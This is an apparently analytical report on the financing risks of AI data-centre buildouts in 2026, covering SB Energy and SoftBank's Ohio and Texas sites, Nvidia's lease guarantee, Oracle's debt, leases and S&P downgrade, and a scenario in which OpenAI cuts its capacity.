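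The capacities of the first three sites below come from Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of the company's November filing. The costs are estimates that assume SB Energy's $173 billion data-centre budget is spread evenly over 8.8 gigawatts.

| Site | Capacity | Building cost (estimate) | Stage | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Austin, Texas | 50 megawatts | $1 billion | Under construction | SoftBank affiliate, 15 years |
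| Milam County, Texas | 753 megawatts | $15 billion | Under construction | OpenAI |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | 8,000 megawatts | $157 billion | Not yet under construction; first part due in 2028 | OpenAI, 20 years |
| Scurry County, Texas | 900 megawatts | No estimate | Planned | None |

For the three contracted sites, these capacities count only the electricity that reaches the computers. Cooling and other equipment need more, so press reports can give a higher figure for the same site. OpenAI (2026) gave 1.2 gigawatts for Milam County when it announced its lease, and some reports give 10 gigawatts for the Ohio campus.

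OpenAI has leased more than 99 percent of SB Energy's contracted capacity. SB Energy describes itself as "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026). Scurry County has no tenant, according to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. Lordstown, one of the two Stargate sites that SoftBank and OpenAI were to develop together, is not among SB Energy's contracted sites.

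In January 2026, SB Energy gave OpenAI, its first big tenant, share warrants worth $3.6 billion at the time and $5.5 billion by June. SB Energy counts them as a discount on OpenAI's rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. At SB Energy's average rent, estimated below, $3.6 billion is about two years' rent on Milam County. OpenAI can exercise some of the warrants when SB Energy lists and the others only if the company reaches certain market values.

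The Ohio campus will occupy the site of a closed uranium-enrichment plant. OpenAI signed 17 leases there in August 2026, and the county expects up to 17 buildings. OpenAI said the first 800 megawatts could rely mostly on existing power lines, while the rest, due by 2032, needs new power plants. The project also needs permits, including one from the US Army Corps of Engineers that requires a federal environmental review. SB Energy applied for that permit on May 27, 2026.

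Outside the United States, SoftBank Corp.'s data centres in Japan add little to the exposure measured here, since the phone company finances itself.

### Money spent, owed and planned

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | $9.48 billion | SoftBank paid this by September 2026 |
| DigitalBridge, the fund manager | $3.1 billion | SoftBank completed the purchase in September 2026 |
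| SB Energy shares | $0.5 billion | SoftBank's part of the January 2026 investment |
| Rent at Cosmos | About $2.5 billion over 15 years | A SoftBank affiliate has signed the lease |
| Data centres at the three contracted sites | About $173 billion | SB Energy's plan, subject to permits and financing |
| Ohio gas plant | $33 billion | Plan without financing at the time of SB Energy's first filing |
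| Ohio power lines | At least $4.2 billion | Public promise by SB Energy and SoftBank |
| Payments to Pike County, Ohio | $1.5 billion | Proposal by county officials |

The first three rows make up the $13 billion. The rent at Cosmos is the only large sum in the table that a SoftBank company definitely still owes. The $173 billion is closer to a forecast, because OpenAI said in its announcement that the Ohio project was conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. SB Energy has signed leases, though, and a lender should check them for what SB Energy would owe OpenAI if it delivered late.

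Some published cost estimates for the Ohio campus are much higher. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development*, cites a New York Times estimate of up to $500 billion. Chips probably account for most of the difference. SB Energy supplies the building, the power connections and the racks, and its customers bring the servers. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) mentions talks about financing up to $350 billion of chips for the site. Adding that to SB Energy's budget gives roughly the New York Times figure. SoftBank does not have to pay for the chips, but it needs a tenant that can pay for them.

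The gas plant is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE gives its cost as $33 billion. According to Latitude Media, SB Energy told investors that it does not expect to own or operate the plant, that a SoftBank affiliate outside SB Energy is developing it, and that nobody had financed or contracted it. The US government will own it. If the government also pays for it, SoftBank may risk only its development costs and the equipment it has ordered. If the plant isn't financed, most of the Ohio campus will have no power, and SB Energy cannot fix that itself.

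The headline $1.5 billion in Pike County's draft terms, which would replace property taxes, combines fixed and conditional payments. SB Energy would pay $120 million between the signing and September 2029 whether or not any building operates (Pike County, 2026). The other $1.38 billion would come from annual payments of about $5.4 million per operating building for 15 years, so SB Energy would make no annual payments for buildings it never built. County officials published these terms for public comment on November 18, and SB Energy had not agreed to them.

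### How SoftBank lost $3.73 billion on generating equipment

Silver Bands 7, a SoftBank subsidiary, signed contracts to buy power generation equipment and paid manufacturers to reserve factory capacity, so that it could supply power to data centres in Ohio and elsewhere in the United States. By September 30, 2026, it had paid 1.5 trillion yen, or $9.48 billion. It then revised its plans because the requirements of its existing and planned projects had changed. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026).

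| | Billion yen | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payments that suppliers will not refund | 457.0 | 2.85 |
| Cost of changing and settling contracts | 140.2 | 0.88 |
| Loss | 597.2 | 3.73 |
| Largest possible rebate on later purchases | | 2.10 |
| Loss if SoftBank earned the whole rebate | | 1.63 |

SoftBank did not count the rebate as an asset, because collecting it depends on what the subsidiary buys over the next ten years. Even if SoftBank earned the full $2.1 billion in equal yearly amounts, the rebate would be worth about $1.4 billion today at an 8 percent discount rate.

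SoftBank had paid most of the cash before the loss appeared, including the $2.85 billion that its accounts treated as an asset until September. About $6.6 billion of the payments remains on its books after the write-off, and SoftBank could lose part of that too if its plans change again.

Goto, SoftBank's finance chief, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the best. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank had reserved far more turbines than it could use. SoftBank's presentation describes the loss as unrelated to PORTS-Pike, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円* (2026). If so, the wasted orders were for other projects, which fits the report of excess reservations.

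SoftBank had reasons to hurry. In Ohio it is planning the power plant, power lines and data centre together to avoid waiting for a crowded regional grid. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes this approach as a possible new way to build very large sites. A developer who waits until the design is final may lose the factory slots to other buyers. In the joint announcement by NVIDIA (2026), Masayoshi Son argues that the next stage of AI needs infrastructure "built at unprecedented speed and scale".

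OpenAI pays rent only on finished capacity, so delay is expensive. SB Energy expects about $430 billion from its data-centre contracts. Spread over 8.8 gigawatts and 20 years, that is roughly $2.4 billion a year for each gigawatt, or almost $20 billion a year for the whole Ohio campus. The equipment loss equals a little over two months of that rent. Reserving turbines early could therefore make sense even if some of the money is wasted, although much of the rent would go to lenders rather than SoftBank.

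That defence works for a site with a tenant, but it is much weaker for equipment that SoftBank ordered for sites without one. SoftBank made a non-refundable advance payment on that equipment, betting that it would find tenants.

No lender or tenant shared this loss. OpenAI had not defaulted and had no completed building to pay for, and Nvidia's guarantee does not apply to equipment that nobody installs. A stress test that begins with OpenAI missing a rent payment would leave out the $3.73 billion loss.

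### Why OpenAI's lease helps SB Energy borrow

With a signed lease, a lender to a half-built data centre can work backwards from the rent to the size of the loan.

At SB Energy's average figures, a gigawatt costs about $20 billion to build and brings in about $2.4 billion a year in rent. As a hypothetical example, if lenders put up $16 billion at 8 percent over 20 years and SB Energy put up the other $4 billion, the loan would cost about $1.6 billion a year. The rent would cover that one and a half times. Without a tenant, no cautious bank would lend nearly that much. The loan terms are invented, but the building cost is realistic. In May 2026 an SB Energy subsidiary raised $999 million in secured notes for the 50-megawatt Cosmos building, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised on the sale. That amount also works out at about $20 billion a gigawatt.

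The lease's value depends on OpenAI's ability to pay, and Nvidia became involved because OpenAI has no credit rating. Fortune (2026) described Nvidia's support as a way to help SB Energy secure financing. According to 李, SB Energy acknowledged in its draft prospectus that its ability to finance the Ohio campus depends heavily on Nvidia's guarantee.

### What a building would be worth if OpenAI left

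The value then depends on the next tenant's rent and how long the building stands empty. The table continues the one-gigawatt example, in billions of dollars. It assumes that OpenAI leaves soon after the building opens, that the new lease lasts 20 years, and that buyers want an 8 percent return. It ignores the cost of maintaining the empty building.

| New rent | Value of the building | Loss on the $16 billion loan | Left of SB Energy's $4 billion |
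|---|---|---|---|
| Same as OpenAI's | 24 | None | All of it |
| Three-quarters | 18 | None | 2 |
| Half | 12 | 4 | Nothing |
| Half, after two empty years | 10.3 | 5.7 | Nothing |

The lenders are repaid in full as long as the new rent is at least two-thirds of OpenAI's. That depends mostly on why OpenAI left. The new rent might be close to the old if OpenAI's customers had moved to rivals, but it might be less than half if they had lost interest in AI.

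Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that many companies could use the Ohio site because much software already runs on Nvidia chips. The separate leases would also let SB Energy find new tenants a few hundred megawatts at a time. State of AI objects that nobody has re-let an AI campus of several gigawatts, and that SB Energy would have to do it just after the best-known AI company had failed. A new tenant would also need chips, and Huang estimates that each generation of chips for the site would bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. If OpenAI's chips were gone or out of date, few companies could afford to replace them.

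Nvidia has agreed to take part of this risk by guaranteeing a minimum value, up to a cap of $105 billion. If OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent, Nvidia can take over the lease, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or buyer, let the lease end, or wait for up to a year while covering certain costs. Reports in July had put the guarantee at $250 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, considers the change in what the guarantee covers more important than the cut in its size.

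Nvidia's $105 billion cap covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, or about $25 billion a gigawatt, which is more than SB Energy's average building cost. Lenders to those buildings would be relying largely on Nvidia. The guarantee also covers some power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, so not all of it protects the buildings. How much Nvidia would actually pay depends on a schedule of minimum values, which its August announcement to investors did not include.

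The guarantee has gaps. Nvidia's obligations start only when a building is ready for service, which SB Energy expects from 2028, so they do not help lenders if OpenAI fails during construction. They end if OpenAI terminates a lease under its own terms or gets a satisfactory credit rating, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA, OpenAI, and SB Energy Detail the 8 IT-GW PORTS-Pike Technology Campus*. A rating can fall again, so it matters to lenders whether the guarantee would then resume. The guarantee also excludes the Milam County site and, unless Nvidia chooses to extend it, the other 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio.

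OpenAI has promised to repay Nvidia anything it pays out, but that promise is worth little because Nvidia would be seeking repayment just after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent.

### Which debts could reach SoftBank

SB Energy had $4.6 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, of which $1.2 billion was due within a year. It held just under $1 billion of unrestricted cash and another $1.2 billion set aside for particular purposes. The published descriptions of those debts do not contradict Goto's principle that project lenders have no recourse to the parent, but confirming it would require checking the terms of each loan.

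Cosmos is the exception in practice, because its tenant is a SoftBank affiliate whose rent, about $167 million a year, repays the $999 million of notes. Noteholders may have no formal claim on SoftBank Group, so it matters to them whether the parent has guaranteed that rent. Cosmos should also be the first site to earn money, in late 2026. *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (Haaland, 2026) reported that SB Energy called the site a data centre in its filing, while its spokesperson described it locally as a research centre with permits for offices and laboratories. SB Energy told investors that it has all the material permits it needs.

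DigitalBridge adds little to what SoftBank must pay. SoftBank now includes the firm's debts in its group accounts, but that does not make the parent company liable for them. SoftBank would probably want to support a business it has just bought, for instance by investing in its new funds, but that would be voluntary.

The bigger demand on SoftBank could be for new equity, the part of the building cost that lenders won't cover. If lenders put up 80 percent of the $173 billion, SB Energy must find about $35 billion. If they put up 70 percent, it must find $52 billion. SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion by listing its shares, and Nvidia has committed $3 billion through two private deals linked to the listing. That would leave a gap of roughly $25 billion with 80 percent lending and $43 billion with 70 percent, not counting any rent from finished buildings. By October the company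 was considering delaying the listing until December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. A delay could also hold up Nvidia's money.

SoftBank has not promised to fill that gap, but as SB Energy's controlling shareholder it would be the obvious company to ask, and it could lose much of what it had already invested if it refused. Over six years, $25 billion is about $4 billion a year, which SoftBank could probably manage in a normal market. It had 5.0 trillion yen ($32 billion) of cash and unused credit lines at the end of September, though it paid OpenAI $10 billion the next day. In November Goto said this was not the time to invest aggressively, because share prices had fallen and lenders were charging more. SB Energy is due to hand over the first Ohio buildings in 2028, so it will need much of the money before then.

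## Measuring how far Oracle depends on OpenAI

Oracle had $664 billion of revenue under contract at the end of August 2026, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI. To serve its customers, Oracle has borrowed about $135 billion and signed $288 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun in August. Its contract with OpenAI lasts five years, while its own leases last 15 to 19 years. SB Energy, by contrast, has a 20-year lease with OpenAI in Ohio, and the rent can go toward its long-term debts.

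If OpenAI took a third less capacity for two years, Oracle could probably keep paying its lenders and landlords, because it has a large software business and could borrow more. But its debt would rise to nearly six times its yearly earnings in the first year, and it would probably lose its investment-grade rating. A much smaller cut could put the rating in doubt.

### What the $664 billion promises

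Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are revenue a company has contracted but not yet earned. Oracle (2026) reported in September that its RPO had grown by $209 billion in a year. In the invented example of Lab and Cloud, Cloud's RPO rises by $350 million on the day Lab signs. Cloud has received no money at that point, may not have a building, and will collect the full sum only if Lab keeps paying for five years.

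RPO also leaves out the cost of doing the work. A $10 billion contract adds $10 billion to RPO even if it costs the supplier $12 billion to fulfil. Under accounting rules, a company can count a contract only if it judges at the start that the customer will probably pay. Oracle made that judgement about OpenAI in 2025, when OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.5-fold in a year.

The 45 percent is OpenAI's $300 billion contract divided by Oracle's $664 billion RPO. S&P put OpenAI at roughly half of Oracle's $638 billion RPO in May, according to PPC Land (2026). The true share could be nearer half, because the contract is for "more than" $300 billion and may not include OpenAI's older orders at Abilene. Either share is lower than in August 2025, when the contract made up about two-thirds of Oracle's $455 billion RPO, assuming that total already included all of it.

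Oracle expects to earn about 13 percent of its RPO, or $86 billion, in the 12 months after August, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, told analysts she expected around half of the RPO to become sales within 36 months (Oracle's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The other half, about $332 billion, would become sales after August 2029. A lender whose loan to Oracle falls due before then should count on at most half of the RPO.

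### Cash out first, revenue later

Oracle's fiscal year runs from June to May, so fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending.

| Fiscal year | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Total revenue | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 57 | 21 | About zero |
| 2026 | 18 | 67 | 56 | −24 |
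| 2027 | 34 | At least 90 | 90 to 95 | −42 (S&P's forecast) |
| 2028 | 77 | 130 | Near the peak | Positive in the second half (Oracle's forecast) |
| 2029 | 129 | 185 | Below the peak | More than 30 (Oracle's target) |
| 2030 | 166 | 225 | | |

The cloud figures from fiscal 2027 on come from the plan Oracle (2025) gave analysts in October 2025. Total revenue comes from Oracle's (2025) finance presentation at the same meeting, except for the fiscal 2027 figure, which Oracle has since raised from $85 billion to at least $90 billion. Oracle (2026) repeated the $225 billion target for fiscal 2030 at its investor day in October. The cash flow and capital spending for 2025 and 2026 come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*.

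If S&P's forecast for this year is right, Oracle will have spent about $66 billion more than it took in over fiscal 2026 and 2027. Oracle is on course so far for the $34 billion in cloud infrastructure revenue. It brought in $7.4 billion from June to August and needs to average $8.9 billion in each of the next three quarters. Fiscal 2028 will be much harder, because that revenue has to more than double again.

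OpenAI supplies a large part of the increase, but Oracle earns nothing from a site until it hands over working machines. At Abilene it had delivered six of the eight buildings by September. The next big campus is in Shackelford County, Texas, and sites in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan come later. In June 2025 Oracle announced a cloud contract, probably with OpenAI, that it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. S&P estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, or about $45 billion on Oracle's plan. That is less than the $60 billion a year that the $300 billion contract averages, so the contract seems likely to reach its full rate in fiscal 2029 or later, when OpenAI will be relying most on outside money to pay its bills.

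Construction delays would push the revenue back further. On September 10 Clayton Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts that the New Mexico data centre was "definitely on track". Two weeks later, news came out that Oracle had sent its force majeure notice for the site. Magouyrk also said that neither New Mexico nor Wisconsin would affect revenue in fiscal 2027. That is probably true, but it offers little reassurance because most of the growth in the table comes after that year.

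### What Oracle owes whether or not OpenAI pays

| Obligation | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowings on August 31, 2026 | $125.3 billion | $7.6 billion due within a year |
| Notes sold in November 2026 | $10.0 billion | Due from 2029 to 2046, at 7% to 8.65% interest |
| Leases signed but not begun on August 31 | $288 billion | Nearly all for data centres |
| Fixed purchase commitments on May 31 | $13 billion | Mostly power for data centres |
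| Capital spending planned from September 2026 to May 2027 | $62 billion to $67 billion | A plan; customers' prepayments cover part of it |

Adding up these rows would be a mistake. Oracle will pay the $288 billion over many years, and discounted at 8 percent it is worth about $155 billion today. The capital spending is a plan, and it is the one large item in the table that Oracle could cut quickly if OpenAI wanted less, as long as Oracle acted before ordering the equipment. Most of this spending presumably goes on chips and the equipment around them, because Oracle leases so many of its large buildings. Once the chips arrive, Oracle has to pay for them and find somebody to use them.

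The leases have grown fastest. They stood at about $100 billion in August 2025 and $248 billion three months later, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*, and reached $260 billion by May 2026. Oracle does not put a lease on its balance sheet until the lease begins, so its reported debts will jump over the next two or three years even if it signs no more contracts.

In the quarter to August, Oracle's operations produced $23.1 billion in cash and it spent $28.5 billion on equipment and buildings, a shortfall of $5.4 billion. Customers paying in advance provided $11.4 billion of the $23.1 billion. Without those payments, the shortfall would have been $16.8 billion.

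### Seventeen years of rent and five years of revenue

The leases have terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Oracle's filing for November 2025, which TechRadar quotes. If a 17-year lease and a five-year customer contract both start in January 2028, the contract ends in January 2033 and Oracle must pay rent for 12 more years. If all the leases and customer contracts were like this, about $85 billion of the $288 billion in rent would fall in years when Oracle has a signed customer, and about $203 billion would fall later. Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* reports that Andrew Chang, the S&P analyst who covers Oracle, called this mismatch between lease and contract lengths an "absolutely key risk".

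However, the $288 billion in rent is spread over 17 years, or about $17 billion a year. If half of the leased space is for OpenAI, its share of the rent is about $8.5 billion a year, compared with the $60 billion a year OpenAI is due to pay. In 2033, a new customer paying a quarter of OpenAI's price would still cover that share.

That customer would not cover the cost of new chips. By then OpenAI's machines will be five years old, and Oracle may have to replace them before it can charge close to today's prices. It can't raise the money by selling the buildings either. David Gonzales of Moody's pointed out to Ranganathan that a company cannot sell or pledge a data centre it only rents.

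### Why S&P cut Oracle to BBB-

S&P lowered Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the last step above junk, on July 9, 2026. It had given Oracle a negative outlook a year earlier, and it now admitted that it had underestimated how much the company would have to invest. S&P had forecast $60 billion of capital spending for fiscal 2027, but Oracle announced $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P raised its forecast of Oracle's cash deficit for that year from $24 billion to nearly $42 billion.

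S&P also thinks Oracle's business is becoming riskier. Companies that run their accounts on Oracle software tend to stay for years and take little capital to serve, while renting out AI chips requires a lot of capital that Oracle recovers only over the life of the contract. S&P expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27 percent of revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60 percent in fiscal 2028.

S&P's greatest concern about a single customer is OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle might be stuck with its leases or have to find new tenants on worse terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare machines for their own services, as 董 notes, but Oracle has much less work of its own to run on them. S&P now tracks OpenAI's commitments to other data-centre operators and chip makers to help judge whether OpenAI will be able to pay.

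S&P gave three conditions under which it could cut the rating again:

- Oracle's debt stays above 4.5 times its earnings.
- Oracle no longer looks likely to have positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029.
- S&P takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry.

Earnings here means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what a business makes before it pays for its debts and equipment. Chang put the ratio at 3.6 in May and expects it to peak at 4.4 in fiscal 2027 or 2028, which leaves almost no room below 4.5. S&P said the outlook was stable, mainly because it expects profits to improve as sites open and believes Oracle would sell more shares to protect its rating.

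According to Ranganathan, Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion in May was 4.3 times its earnings, though she notes that analysts measure both debt and earnings differently. PPC Land wrote that S&P had added $260 billion of future leases to Oracle's debt. S&P can't have added the whole sum at once, because that would have raised the debt to about 13 times earnings.

Moody's and Fitch still rated Oracle one step higher than S&P in August, though Moody's had a negative outlook and warned that its own measure of the ratio could approach 5 for a time. Many bond indexes use the middle of the three ratings, so Oracle would probably leave the investment-grade indexes only if two agencies rated it junk. Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, called this a medium-term risk.

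Losing its investment-grade rating would cost Oracle money straight away. Investors whose rules require investment-grade bonds would have to sell Oracle's. The interest on a $10 billion credit line and the terms of the debt behind a campus in Michigan both depend on Oracle's rating. Oracle has warned that a lower rating could also affect the terms of its data-centre leases.

### If OpenAI took a third less for two years

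The example covers fiscal 2028 and 2029, from June 2027 to May 2029, when S&P expects Oracle's debt ratio to be at or just past its peak. It assumes that OpenAI stays in business and that Oracle agrees to the cut, as a supplier with one dominant customer might. These are the other assumptions:

- Without the cut, Oracle's revenue would match its plan, at $130 billion and then $185 billion.
- OpenAI would have paid $45 billion of that in fiscal 2028 and $60 billion in fiscal 2029.
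- Oracle's earnings are half of its revenue. They were about 45 percent in fiscal 2026.
- Oracle saves a tenth of the lost revenue on electricity and running costs.
- Debt, counting leases, would have been $286 billion in both years. That is 4.4 times fiscal 2028 earnings, which matches the peak that S&P expects.
- Oracle finds no other customer, keeps to its investment plans and borrows at 8 percent to replace the missing earnings. Any tax saving is ignored.

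The debt figure is an estimate, but it is close to $290 billion, the sum of Oracle's $135 billion of borrowings and the $155 billion present value of its future leases. Amounts in the next table are in billions of dollars.

| | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 15 | 20 |
| Running costs saved | 1.5 | 2 |
| Lost earnings | 13.5 | 18 |
| Earnings left | 51.5 | 74.5 |
| Debt at the end of the year | 300 | 320 |

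Oracle would lose $35 billion of revenue and $31.5 billion of earnings over the two years. Earnings would fall almost as much as revenue because Oracle's costs hardly change when capacity sits idle. Once all the leases have begun, Oracle would owe about $2.8 billion a year in rent on the idle third of OpenAI's space. If half of Oracle's $135 billion of borrowing paid for OpenAI's machines, interest on the idle third would be about $1.8 billion a year at 8 percent. That estimate is a little high because Oracle's older debt has lower rates. The lost revenue would have covered the rent and interest, so adding them to the $31.5 billion would count them twice.

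The next table gives debt divided by earnings, first for this case and then for some variations.

| Case | Fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Cut, and others rent all the spare capacity at two-thirds of OpenAI's price | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Cut, and the capacity stays empty | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Cut, capacity empty, and sales to other customers stop growing after fiscal 2028 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

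Oracle's ratio goes over the 4.5 limit in the first year in every case with a cut, even when Oracle fills all the space at a discount. In this example, losing $1.2 billion of earnings, or about 3 percent of its business from OpenAI, would be enough to pass that limit in fiscal 2028. S&P would look at whether the ratio stayed high, so one bad year might not lead to a downgrade.

In the third row, the ratio falls back to 4.3 in the second year only because sales to other customers grow from $85 billion to $125 billion. If those sales stayed flat, the ratio would keep rising, although Oracle would surely buy fewer chips and so borrow less than the table assumes. A slump in AI spending that hurt OpenAI would probably hurt some of Oracle's other AI customers too, so the last row is plausible.

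Oracle's free cash flow would be damaged less than its credit rating. The company is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029, and about $10 billion would remain after the lost earnings and extra interest. Oracle would still meet S&P's condition about positive cash flow by that year, but only if the rest of its plan worked.

If Oracle lost its whole AI business, it could still pay its bondholders, but not its landlords as well. Everything it sells apart from cloud infrastructure brought in $11.9 billion from June to August, or about $48 billion a year. At the fiscal 2026 margin, that would leave about $21 billion of earnings a year. Interest on $135 billion of debt at 8 percent would take about $11 billion and the future leases about $17 billion, so Oracle would have to renegotiate its leases or sell assets.

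### How good are Oracle's answers?

In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted an analyst who thought that Oracle had "too many eggs in the OpenAI basket" when OpenAI was no longer the clear leader in AI. Alex Haissl of the broker Rothschild & Co Redburn, who recommends selling Oracle's shares, told Ranganathan that investors were assuming the sites would open on time and earn the promised profits. Algebris, an investment firm, contrasted Oracle with Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all entered the boom with debt below one year's earnings.

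Oracle says it has plenty of other customers. Its backlog grew by $68 billion in the quarter to November 2025, which it attributed to Meta, Nvidia and others. Meta can pay its bills. But Oracle said in September that the contracts it had just signed would not affect revenue until fiscal 2028 or later. They make Oracle safer in the long run but do little to help in the year when its debt ratio peaks.

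Oracle's strongest answer is that some customers now pay for the chips. In its results for the quarter to February, Oracle (2026) explained that customers with newer contracts either pay in advance, so that Oracle can buy the chips with their money, or buy the chips themselves for Oracle to run. Oracle (2026) reported that these arrangements covered $75 billion of equipment by June. A customer who has paid up front has much more to lose by leaving, and Oracle has much less debt tied to that customer.

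S&P also gave Oracle credit for this. But the terms apply mainly to recent contracts, and OpenAI signed in 2025. OpenAI also expects to burn $278 billion by 2030, so it is poorly placed to pay years in advance. Prepayments probably protect Oracle mainly against the risk that its other customers don't pay. They are also a kind of debt, since Oracle has to supply the computing later without receiving any more cash for it.

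Oracle also raised almost $35 billion by selling shares in 2026: $5 billion from preferred shares that will convert into ordinary ones, $20 billion from ordinary shares between June and August, and another $9.9 billion in November. The total is slightly more than the earnings lost in the two-year example. Shareholders would take that loss before lenders did, which is why S&P treats the sales as a reason not to cut the rating further. However, most of the money is going into new sites, so Oracle will not have it as cash if OpenAI asks for easier terms.

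Magouyrk said in September that Oracle's AI chips were in use 97.9 percent of the time, and that those whose contracts came up for renewal that quarter rented for 20 percent more than before. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This is evidence that old chips keep their value while machines are scarce, and it counts against the gloomier forecasts of how fast they become worthless.

This is weaker evidence about a sudden loss of OpenAI, because four-year-old chips date from 2022, before Oracle built at anything like this scale. If OpenAI gave up a third of the 4.5 gigawatts planned for it, Oracle would have to find other customers for 1.5 gigawatts while the most prominent buyer was cutting back. That is nearly twice the capacity Oracle delivered to all its AI customers in its record summer quarter. S&P expects more competition for tenants, because SpaceX has begun leasing computing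 to Anthropic and Alphabet and Meta may do the same. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX was for 180 days, and either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to PPC Land. Oracle would not want many customers on those terms, because it has 17 years of rent to pay.

Oracle's claim to be fully funded for the OpenAI contract deserves the most care, because the money it counted in its November 20 statement includes financing from suppliers. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle told investors on October 28 it would raise no more than $20 billion in total from the markets over fiscal 2027 to 2030, apart from refinancing old debt. The November sales of shares and notes, which began five days later, used up nearly all of that amount.

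Being fully funded means that Oracle can afford to build the sites, but OpenAI may still be unable to afford to rent them. The plan relies on customers' payments to turn free cash flow positive by early 2028. If OpenAI rented a third less, Oracle would need about $30 billion that is not in the plan. It would have to exceed its $20 billion limit, rely more on suppliers or stop building. Lenders have some reason to think Oracle would exceed the limit, because it said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026 and then sold $10 billion of notes in November.

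Oracle reports its next results on December 14. If the increase in RPO again comes from customers who pay in advance, Oracle's dependence on OpenAI will have shrunk a little more. A lender should also subtract the prepayments from the quarter's operating cash flow, because they can improve it before Oracle has earned the money.

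## Tracing the debt to other suppliers, landlords and lenders

Banks and bond investors have lined up about $77 billion for five sites where Oracle plans to run machines for OpenAI. The companies that own the sites owe this money, not Oracle. In September 2026 the banks behind the New Mexico loan could not sell it at full price. Delays there and in Wisconsin will make it harder for the owners to replace their building loans with longer-term ones.

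Among OpenAI's other large suppliers, CoreWeave is the least able to absorb a loss. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia could afford one, but they also own OpenAI shares and would lose money on those at the same time.

### Who owns the sites and who lent the money

| Site | Developer | Debt ($ billion) | Who arranged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, which owns it with Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure | 7.1 | Société Générale |
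| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 23.25 | JPMorgan Chase and MUFG |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 14.75 | JPMorgan Chase and MUFG |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure, a Blue Owl company | About 18 | Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | About 14 | Bank of America, with the bond manager Pimco |

The split between the two Vantage loans comes from a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Octus, a credit-news service, names the developers in New Mexico and Wisconsin, and Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) names the one in Michigan. The Abilene figure covers only one loan, reported by 华尔街见闻, so the total debt there may be higher. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI shelved plans to use another 800 megawatts at Abilene, after financing negotiations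 and changes in OpenAI's needs, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026).

The lenders are relying on Oracle because it has a credit rating and OpenAI has none. The market price of these loans can therefore fall when Oracle's credit weakens, even if OpenAI has paid every bill. A banker told Octus that Oracle was a strong tenant from a real-estate perspective. Dubitsky (2026) writes that OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating" in *AI Patient Zero*, a blog post that argues the rating is far too high.

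### How a building loan is supposed to work

1. The developer signs a long lease with Oracle and sets up a company that owns only that site.
2. A few lead banks promise the company the whole loan, in return for a fee.
3. The lead banks sell pieces of the loan to other banks and then to investment funds, which bankers call syndication.
4. The company draws the money as construction goes on. It has no rent yet, so the loan usually has to cover the interest too.
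5. When the building opens and Oracle starts paying, the company borrows for longer, often by selling bonds, and repays the banks.

For the New Mexico data center loan, four lead banks brought in others until there were about 20, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). They then set out to sell the debt to more banks and institutional investors, and expected commitments by late November 2025, according to *Banks lend $18 billion for Oracle-tied data center project*.

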